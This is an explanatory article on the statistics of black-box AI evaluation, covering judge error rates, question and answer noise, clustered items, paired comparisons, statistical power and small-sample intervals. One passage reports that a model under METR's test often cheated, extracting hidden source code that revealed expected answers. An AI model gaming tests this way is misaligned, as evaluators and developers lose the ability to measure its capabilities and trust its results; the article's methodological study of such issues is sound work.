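# Evaluating AI systems from the outside with noisy answers, limited queries and imperfect graders

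## What a black-box evaluation measures and where error enters

A black-box evaluation tests an AI system using only its outputs. The evaluator gives the system chosen questions or tasks, grades the responses, and draws a conclusion about what the system can do or how often it fails. The evaluator cannot see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat this as the lowest level on a scale of access. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text, or lets the evaluator train the model further on custom data. White-box access exposes all the internals. Reading the model's written-out reasoning, its chain of thought, still counts as black-box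 access on this scale.

### Who runs these tests, and why from the outside

Developers test their own models before release, companies test models they plan to build on, and outside bodies test models to check the developers' claims. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has draft guidance for all of these evaluators. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also lists purchasing staff and business managers among the people who use the results.

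Some outside evaluators are government bodies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some covered unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weakened or absent safeguards. Other evaluators are independent, such as the nonprofit METR, which publishes its model evaluations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists tests run in partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as an evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen that METR ran with no company involvement.

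Developers have reasons to limit outsiders to queries. Charnock and colleagues explain that deeper access can leak trade secrets. For example, someone who sees the probabilities behind each output can work out details of a model's size and architecture. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. Even query access tends to be short. Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator with no arrangement with the developer has to use the commercial service. Its safety filters can hide what the model can do, and its rate limits can keep the number of queries too small for a firm statistical result.

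A few evaluators now get much more access, but the developer still sets the terms. Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story. OpenAI later signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that include access to some internal resources, as IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to. Developers also control what government institutes can test. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's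 new models.

Developers use evidence from outside assessments when they decide whether to release a model and with what protections. A buyer may use a score to choose between two products. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add to the evidence for the company's claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

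### One question, from start to finish

Suppose a retailer has built an assistant on a hosted language model and wants to know how often the assistant correctly answers customers' questions about returns. The old scripted chatbot got 55% right, and the retailer will switch if the new assistant does better. An analyst pulls 500 questions from the customer-service log. In one of them, a customer bought a kettle 40 days ago, has lost the receipt and wants her money back. Each question or task in an evaluation is called an *item*.

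The analyst first has to choose the *target quantity*, which is the number the test should estimate. Here it is the share of correct answers across all the returns questions that customers ask. The 500 items are a sample of that larger set, and a different 500 would give a somewhat different score. This variation is called *question noise*. If the log covers only January, when people return Christmas presents, the score may also be biased, and adding more January questions would not fix that.

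NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. A difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy carry extra uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. The retailer needs generalized accuracy, the broader target, because it cares about future customers.

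The kettle question then goes through the *harness*, the software around the model in a test. The harness adds instructions, may supply tools such as a search function, and extracts the final answer from the reply. Its errors can look like the model's errors. If the harness cuts replies off at 200 words and the model gives its answer at word 210, a correct answer scores zero.

The harness sends the question to an *endpoint*, the provider's service address for the model. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is joint guidance on this kind of testing from government institutes in ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the US, the UK and the EU. It warns that providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one provider may limit inputs to a shorter length, or store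 the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. The guidance recommends recording the provider and model version, and comparing a small first batch with published scores before paying for the full run.

The assistant replies that the customer can have a refund, but it may refuse if asked again, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. This variation is called *answer noise*. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero does not remove all of it, because the way a provider batches requests can still change the output.

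The *grader* decides whether the reply was right. It can be a person, an answer key, a test program or another language model. A language model used as a grader is called a *judge*. Suppose the shop's limit is 30 days, but the assistant confidently cites a 60-day limit. A judge that hasn't been given the shop's policy might well accept this. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends that evaluators check judges against human grades on a representative sample. It also cautions that the wish to automate can lead evaluators to measure what is easy to score by machine instead of what they set out to measure.

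Finally, the analyst scores each answer 1 if it was marked correct and 0 if it was marked wrong, and takes the average. The analyst also has to choose how to count repeated attempts. Counting an item as solved if any of five attempts succeeds measures something different from the average attempt, and a customer sees only one attempt. The retailer compares the average with 55% and makes its decision.

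### Standard error, confidence interval and bias

Write θ for the target quantity, here the assistant's true accuracy, n for the number of items, and p̂ for the observed score. If the analyst repeated the whole study with fresh questions, p̂ would come out a little different each time. The *standard error* is the typical distance between p̂ and its average over such repetitions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For scores of 0 or 1 on independently drawn items, the standard error is then approximately:

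SE = √( p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n )

The n sits under a square root, so halving the standard error takes four times as many items. A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it:

p̂ ± 1.96 × SE

In about 95 of 100 repetitions, an interval built this way contains the average that the repeated scores settle around. People usually read it as a statement about the truth, which is safe only if that average equals θ. Any gap between the two is *bias*:

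bias = (average of p̂ over repetitions) − θ

The standard error would not reveal such a gap. The textbook chapter *Reliability*, from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly consistent but all wrong.

### Two ways for a grader to be wrong

A grader's rate of agreement with people does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, so statisticians use two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the grader reports the property being counted when it is present. *Specificity* is the probability that the grader does not report the property when it is absent. The *false-positive rate* is one minus the specificity.

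In the retailer's test, the property is correctness. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses q₁ for the sensitivity, which here is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer, and q₀ for the specificity, the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The chance that it accepts a wrong answer is therefore 1 − q₀. If the retailer counted failures instead, the two values would swap, so a report of either has to state which property it refers to.

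The average judged score has two parts, the correct answers that the judge accepts and the wrong answers that it also accepts:

average of p̂ = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

### The retailer's 500 items

Let the assistant's true accuracy be 50%, and let the judge have a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 for correct answers. On average 250 of the 500 replies are correct, and the judge accepts 225 of them. The other 250 are wrong, and it accepts 75 of those. That makes 300 accepted replies and an expected score of 60%:

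0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

At a score of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%, entirely above the old chatbot's 55%. The switch appears to have good statistical support, so the retailer makes it and ends up with an assistant that is worse than the old chatbot.

This result would be typical. If the retailer repeated the study many times with fresh questions, only about one in 200 of its 95% intervals would contain the true 50%, instead of the 190 in 200 expected of a valid interval.

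Grading more items would not make this judge's mistakes cancel out, because it wrongly accepts 75 replies and wrongly rejects only 25. The two kinds of mistake balance only at a true accuracy of 75%. Lee and colleagues use the same error rates in their own illustration, where the judge overestimates accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and underestimates it when the true figure is above 75%. An assistant with a true accuracy of 90% would score 84% on average.

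The judge's errors also distort comparisons between systems. The true gap between a system that is right 50% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time is 40 points, but this judge shows a gap of 24. If its error rates are the same on both systems, it multiplies every gap by 0.6, which is its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, known as *Youden's J*. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that judges that give marks on a scale, rather than grading answers as right or wrong, raise similar issues.

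### What more data can fix

The obvious response to a doubtful score is to collect more items. With the same assistant and the same judge, a typical study would look like this:

| Items | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval around a score of 60% | Contains the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.9 | 46.4% to 73.6% | Yes |
| 500 | 2.2 | 55.7% to 64.3% | No |
| 5,000 | 0.7 | 58.6% to 61.4% | No |
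| 50,000 | 0.2 | 59.6% to 60.4% | No |

Only the smallest study's interval contains the true value, and only because it is so wide. As the studies get larger, their intervals narrow around the wrong value.

Question noise and answer noise shrink as data accumulates, though they respond to different kinds of data: new items reduce both, while repeated answers to the same items reduce only answer noise. Bias stays where it is. The two combine in the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the score and the truth:

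mean squared error = bias² + SE²

For the retailer, the bias is 10 points, and the standard error falls to 10 points at 24 items. Beyond that, most of the expected error comes from the judge. With 500 items the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 10.2 points, and an infinite number of items would only reduce it to 10. Paying people to regrade some of the judge's verdicts would help more than paying for more items, because it would reveal the judge's error rates and allow a correction. The same reasoning applies to a January-only log or a harness that cuts off long replies.

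In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, the interface through which programs send queries to a model. METR (2026) wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

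The interval from 5 to 40 hours accounts for noise under one grading rule but not for the choice of rule, and both of the other estimates fall outside it. More runs could narrow the interval but would not settle whether a cheating attempt should count. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

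## Noise from the choice of questions and from varying answers

An evaluator can collect more data by adding questions to the test or by asking for more answers to the existing questions. Which works better depends on how much of the noise comes from the choice of questions and how much from varying answers. To study this noise separately from grading errors, we assume for now that the grading is perfect.

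### Splitting the variance

If the retailer's assistant answered the kettle question thousands of times, it would get some fraction right, say 80%. This fraction, x, is the item's success rate. It is near 1 for easy items and near 0 for hard ones. The true accuracy θ is the average of x over all the items that could have been asked. In a single run, the assistant scores either 1 or 0 on the kettle question, partly by luck.

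The variance of a score is its average squared distance from its mean. For one answer to one randomly chosen item, it has two parts:

- V, the variance of x across items, which is the source of question noise
- S, the variance of repeated answers to the same item, averaged over items, which is the source of answer noise

With K answers per item, the luck partly cancels and S shrinks to S/K. V does not shrink, because asking about the kettle again reveals nothing about the questions that never made it into the sample. Averaging over n independently drawn items divides both parts by n:

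variance of the score = (V + S/K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. For right-or-wrong scores, the answers to an item have variance x(1 − x), and V and S add up to θ(1 − θ). So with one answer per item, the standard error formula used for the retailer's test already covers both kinds of noise.

Miller works through a case where success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. V is then 1/12 and S is 1/6. For a test of 500 items:

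| Answers per item (K) | V + S/K | Cut in variance | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | none | 2.2 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 1/12 | 2/3 | 1.3 |

Collecting four answers per item instead of one halves the variance. Adding 500 new items with one answer each would also halve it, with 1,000 calls in total instead of 2,000, so repeats make most sense when new items are scarce or expensive to write. An evaluator who repeats items has to average the answers to each item first and then calculate the standard error from the 500 averages. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points instead of the correct 1.6.

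Two tests with the same accuracy can have very different mixtures of V and S. NIST found an example in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models were fairly consistent on each table problem but did much better on some than on others. On the logic problems, success varied less between questions and the models were less consistent on each one. Repeated answers would therefore reduce the noise more on the logic problems. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the mixture with the intraclass correlation, V/(V + S), which is 1/3 in Miller's even-spread case.

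Answer noise can be large even when a fixed test program does the grading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites work by Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug-fixing tasks. Across 60,000 attempts, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, while many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points.

### Why lowering the temperature is not a cure

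Answer noise comes from random word choice. Miller advises against reducing this randomness by lowering the temperature, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature.

If true-or-false questions have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, setting the temperature to zero lowers S to zero but raises V from 1/12 to 1/4. The model then always gives its more probable answer, so it always gets a question with a success rate of 0.6 right and one with a rate of 0.4 wrong. The total for one answer per question is still 1/4, but repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

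Setting the temperature to zero can also introduce bias. Suppose a model's success rates on individual questions are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1. Its average accuracy is 67% at the normal temperature. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every question with a success rate above 0.5, which is 75% of them. A retailer that tests its assistant at temperature zero but runs it at the normal temperature would overestimate its accuracy by 8 points.

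Measurements on real models also show one kind of noise falling as the other rises. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Answer noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

An evaluator with grey-box access to the probability of each possible answer can eliminate answer noise by using the probability of the correct answer as the score. This doesn't work when the model reasons in writing before it answers.

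### Questions that come in groups

So far we have treated each item as an independent draw, but many tests contain groups of related items. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of them wrong, so the ten questions provide less information than ten questions about different passages would.

Clustered standard errors account for this. With s̄ for the average score, the calculation starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for related items:

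SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same group. When items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Items | Groups | Clustered SE divided by ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|---|
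| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 |
| MGSM (school maths in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 |

A ratio of 3.05 means the variance is about 9.3 times as large, so DROP's 9,622 questions measure accuracy about as precisely as 1,030 independent ones would.

An evaluator can predict the loss before running the test. If each group has m items and the scores of two items from the same group have correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by the *design effect*:

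1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the retailer's 500 questions came from 100 long customer chats, five from each, with a ρ of 0.3. The design effect would be 2.2, and the standard error at a score of 60% would rise from 2.2 percentage points to 3.2.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates. A small maths model answered 100 problems at a time. When the problems came from 100 templates, the score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws. When they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each, it varied by 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide as before, and only 51% of them contained the true value. With a ρ of 0.74, the design effect predicted most of this increase in variation, a factor of 2.8 against the measured 3.5. Qiu attributes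 the gap to the limited supply of templates. A draw of 100 uses up a large part of the pool, so such draws vary less than the textbook formula assumes.

The grouping matters much less in SWE-bench Verified, which takes its tasks from 12 software repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories instead of the whole set raised the variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

Clustered methods need a reasonable number of groups. Qiu tried a version that repeatedly resamples whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 85% of the time with 10 templates, 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one, since a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. When Qiu instead took ρ from the results of 10 past submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the intervals contained the true value 94% or 95% of the time.

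### Comparing two systems on the same items

Suppose the retailer tries a second assistant. If assistants A and B answer different questions, one may get an easier set by luck, and the variance of the gap between their scores is the sum of the two variances. If they answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both scores, so part of the question noise cancels in the gap.

To use this, the analyst subtracts B's score from A's on every item and calculates the standard error of the differences. Write V_A, S_A, V_B and S_B for the variances of the two systems. The answer noise of A is independent of the answer noise of B, so only the success rates can move together. With K answers per item from each system:

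variance of the gap = (ω² + S_A/K + S_B/K) / n

ω² = V_A + V_B − 2 × Cov(x_A, x_B)

The covariance, Cov, is large when the same items are easy or hard for both systems. The quantity ω² is the question noise that remains after pairing. It would be zero if the two systems' success rates matched on every item.

If both systems have evenly spread success rates, with a correlation of 0.5 between them, ω² is 1/12 instead of the unpaired 1/6. Pairing therefore halves the variance if there is no answer noise. With one answer per item, pairing reduces the variance by only a sixth, because it doesn't reduce answer noise. Averaging repeated answers does reduce that noise, so the two methods are most useful together.

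For right-or-wrong scores, only the questions the systems disagree on affect the gap. Say A alone is right on 70 of the 500 questions and B alone is right on 55. A leads by 15 questions, or 3 points, and the standard error of the lead is about √(70 + 55) / 500, or 2.2 points. The 95% interval runs from about −1.4 to 7.4 points, so the retailer can't yet tell which assistant is better. An unpaired calculation at 50% accuracy would have given a standard error of 3.2 points.

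Pairing costs nothing extra, but it requires item-level results. Someone who has only two published averages has to use the wider unpaired interval.

### How large the two kinds of noise are in practice

Miller's correlations and success rates are hypothetical. Wang measured real ones by comparing every pair of models on each of many tests, more than 100,000 pairs in total. Some of the data came from public leaderboards with one answer per question. But for MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, Wang had about 1,000 answers from each model to each question.

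For most pairs of models with similar scores, the total paired variance (the variance of the difference between their scores on one item, with one answer from each model) was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. This is also the variance of a single model's score on one item so, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the gap between two such models is about equal to the standard error of either score.

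The distribution of success rates explains the rule. In Wang's model, success rates follow a Beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, so most items are answered either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Half of the variance p(1 − p) is then question noise and half is answer noise. Two similar systems have nearly the same success rate on each item, so pairing removes the question noise. Each system's answer noise still contributes half of p(1 − p), for a total of p(1 − p).

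Wang also found that after pairing, answer noise usually exceeds question noise at the usual temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from answers. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same model and were tested on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging repeated answers can therefore reveal much smaller differences between models.

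Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the gap (points) | Gap needed for significance at the 5% level (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

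When there are only a few answers per item, the item averages still contain answer noise. Their variance is V + S/K, so the analyst has to subtract S/K to estimate the question noise, V. Without this correction, Wang's estimates of the paired question noise on MATH500 were off by about 70% with five answers per item.

The rule has exceptions. The differences are noisier than p(1 − p) on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guessing. One bug-fixing system was an outlier because it used a deterministic filter instead of drawing a fresh answer. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the pattern may not hold for other measures, such as rates of harmful behaviour. Wang also did not adjust for grouped questions, which Miller and Qiu show can matter a great deal.

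### How many items a comparison needs

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists. Evaluators commonly aim for 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

A difference counts as significant in a standard test when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap is exactly that large, the observed gap will fall short about half the time. For the observed gap to exceed the threshold in 80% of studies, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

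Suppose the retailer wants to detect a true gap of 3 points between two assistants that are each right about half the time. The standard error has to be 3/2.8, or about 1.07 points. With paired items, one answer each and Wang's rule, the variance per item is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so:

n = 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.03² ≈ 2,200 items

The same calculation gives the smallest gap that a test of a given size can detect:

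| Items | Smallest gap detectable with 80% power (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 |
| 164 (HumanEval) | 10.9 |
| 500 (SWE-bench Verified) | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 2,200 | 3.0 |

With the retailer's 500 items, an observed gap must exceed 4.4 points to be significant. A true 3-point gap would therefore reach significance only about 27% of the time, and the observed gap would then be an overestimate. At 90% accuracy the variance is smaller, and about 800 items are enough.

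Miller calculates that detecting the same 3-point gap takes 969 items, and concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000. He assumes no answer noise and sets ω² to 1/9, which in the even-spread case corresponds to a correlation of 1/3 between the success rates. (Miller derives the 1/9 from a correlation of 0.5, but that would give 1/12 and about 730 items.) With the same ω² of 1/9, an S of 1/6 for each system and one answer per item, the test needs almost 3,900 items. Repeated answers help when the number of items is fixed. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 items, going from one answer per item to ten lowers the detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

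Even a very large test can fail to separate models with close scores. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Only average scores were published, so the paper had to use an unpaired test, and a paired test might have separated more of the models.

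Developers of AI agents often repeat the whole test instead of adding items, but detecting the gaps they report would take many repeats. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) found a median reported gap of 3.4 points across nine papers on methods that automatically improve agents. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes 23 independent runs of each method, and detecting a gap of 1.2 points takes 181. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimated that, on a single coding task, detecting an upgrade of the underlying model would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling the coding agents apart would take 39 to 113.

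### Does question noise count when the tasks are fixed?

Rerunning the same tasks is enough only if the evaluator cares about those particular tasks rather than a wider set. Researchers disagree about how often that is the case.

Wang argues that almost every confidence interval should include the noise from the choice of questions. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would give the same scores. But a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each score has a standard deviation of 5 points across sets of questions. Wang therefore calls the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper incorrect, since they reflect only variation between runs, and makes a similar criticism of work by Madaan and colleagues that measures variation between training seeds.

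Wang allows exceptions. The questions on a driving theory test may be published in advance, and a learner only has to know those questions. If a model solved an important open problem in mathematics, a sample size of one would not be a reason to dismiss the result.

NIST accepts accuracy on either a fixed benchmark or the wider population of questions as a target, but requires different intervals for them. For a fixed benchmark, the variance is only S/(K × n), so the ordinary formula gives intervals that are too wide. In Miller's even-spread case with one answer to each of 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 points for the fixed benchmark and 2.2 for the wider population. Estimating S takes at least two answers per item, since a single answer can't show how much answers to the same item vary.

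A lead can be significant when only run-to-run noise is counted but not when question noise is included. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measured standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points between whole runs of an agent test. At the median of 1.5 points, it takes nine runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These run counts account only for run-to-run noise. If the test has 500 tasks and ω² is 1/9, question noise adds a standard error of 1.5 points to the difference between two agents' scores. A 2-point lead would not be significant for the wider population of tasks, even after infinitely many runs.

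For closely related systems, ω² is far smaller. In Wang's comparison of two training runs, leaving out question noise would have barely changed the interval, so a developer comparing two versions of the same model can often include only the noise from reruns. Leaving out question noise is much riskier when comparing products from different companies, whose strengths may lie in different tasks. Most people who read that one agent beats another also want to know which will do better on their own work, and an interval based only on reruns is too narrow for that.

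### Very small numbers of runs

Some tests are so expensive that evaluators run them only a handful of times. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

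The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score relies on the normal approximation, which treats the average of many results as following a bell curve. The approximation is poor with only ten results. If a model fails all ten times, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. If the model succeeds once, the interval extends below zero.

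Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulated tests with known true accuracy to measure the problem. Even with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was worse with fewer items. The bootstrap, which estimates noise by resampling the observed results, also gave poor intervals on small samples.

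Better methods are easy to compute. The *exact*, or Clopper-Pearson, interval consists of the true success rates that are compatible with the result. For 3 successes in 10, its lower end is the rate at which 3 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it tends to be wider than necessary. The *Wilson* interval is an approximation designed for proportions, and it is usually narrower.

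A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believed before the test, and updates it with the results. Under an even prior, where every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, k successes in n attempts give a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The middle 95% of it is the interval. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score, and Bayesian methods for small comparisons and grouped questions. Their simulations are relevant to the common objection that the choice of prior is subjective. The even prior generally did no worse than the normal approximation, even when the true accuracies clustered near one end of the range.

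| Method | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 0% to 31% | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% |
| Wilson | 0% to 28% | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% |
| Bayesian, even prior | 0% to 28% | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% |

The exact intervals for the two checkpoints overlap from 26% to 65%, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether the checkpoints differ, so a direct comparison is better. Fisher's exact test takes as given that 9 of the 20 attempts succeeded. If the checkpoints were equally good, any 9 of the 20 attempts would be equally likely to be the successful ones, and a split at least as uneven as 3 to 6 would occur about 37% of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The difference is therefore far from statistically significant. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 40 attempts per checkpoint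 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A p-value of 0.37 doesn't show that the checkpoints are equal, though. Fisher's test is conservative in small samples, and it had little power with ten attempts per checkpoint. With even priors, the Bayesian calculation gives a probability of about 90% that the newer checkpoint is better. This makes an improvement likely, but it is still weak evidence for one as specific as a doubling.

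AISI called the newer checkpoint's cyber results stronger, and it had evidence beyond the 20 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network that no earlier model had finished. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index. It also found the newer checkpoint much stronger, while the earlier one was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The index included AISI's simulated networks, so this finding is partly based on the same attempts. But large gains on other benchmarks contributed too, and together they make a real improvement much more likely than the 20 attempts do.

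All the intervals for The Last Ones describe success on one simulated network. In the variance formula, n is 1 and K is 10, so more attempts would make the estimated success rate on that network more precise but would not reduce the question noise. To estimate how long a task models can complete, AISI used a larger set of tasks and resampled both the tasks and the runs within them, so its error bars covered both kinds of noise. Only six of those tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and its error bars were very wide at the upper end.

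## Variation from prompts, harnesses and changing endpoints

If an analyst runs a test 100 times with the same prompt, all 100 scores share any error the prompt introduces. Suppose the retailer's test asks for a one-word answer. The assistant may tell the kettle customer "yes", even though it would have compared her 40 days with the shop's 30-day limit and said no if it had room for a few sentences. More runs would only measure the accuracy of the one-word answers more precisely. The harness, the endpoint's hardware and the model version on the day of the test can introduce shared errors in the same way.

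Whether the prompt's effect counts as error depends on what the score is meant to measure. If customers will use the assistant with exactly the prompt used in the test, the effect belongs in the score. It is an error if the shop uses a different prompt, or if people read the score as a fact about the model in general.

### Prompt wording and answer format

Superficial changes to a prompt can change scores substantially. Messing (2026) cites several examples in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the formatting could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Alzahrani and colleagues found that small changes to the order of the answer options in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, moved models by up to eight places in the ranking.

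Those are the largest effects the two groups found. Rewording alone seems to matter much less when the answer format stays the same. Messing compared MMLU's original instructions with paraphrases by a language model. Wording by itself explained less than 1% of the variance in scores, and another 8% came from particular wordings suiting particular questions. Messing treats these figures as lower bounds, because paraphrases by one model may resemble each other more than prompts by different researchers would.

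Even modest prompt effects matter if an evaluator tries several prompts and reports the best score. The highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts will on average score 1.54 standard deviations too high. If the standard deviation between prompts is 3 points, the reported score will be about 4.6 points too high.

### How far ordinary intervals fall short

To find out where the error in an evaluation comes from, Messing ran experiments that tested every combination of set-up options. In the safety experiment, three judges graded 141 responses as safe or unsafe, with eight repeats for each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, which took 50,760 calls. The MMLU experiment varied the prompts and temperatures of three tested models on 200 questions and graded their answers against an answer key. In another experiment, judges assessed the political leaning of 150 items,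 either on a scale from 1 to 5 or by choosing between two responses.

Messing then fitted a statistical model that splits the variance of individual scores into parts. The table leaves out the smaller ones:

| Experiment | Differences between items in a category | Item × judge | Item × prompt | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 18% | 44% | 4% | 29% |
| MMLU | 43% | 21% (item × tested model) | 8% | 20% |
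| Political leaning, 1 to 5 | 72% | 13% | 3% | 9% |
| Political leaning, pairs | 13% | 30% | 4% | 31% |

"Item × judge" means that judges disagree about particular items, even after accounting for some judges being stricter overall. In the safety experiment, the judges agreed on most responses and split over a few borderline ones. The largest source of variance differs between experiments, and it changed when the same judges switched from rating on a scale to comparing pairs, so an evaluator has to measure it for each new test. Messing found that a pilot with 30 items was enough to identify the largest source, though not to estimate every source precisely.

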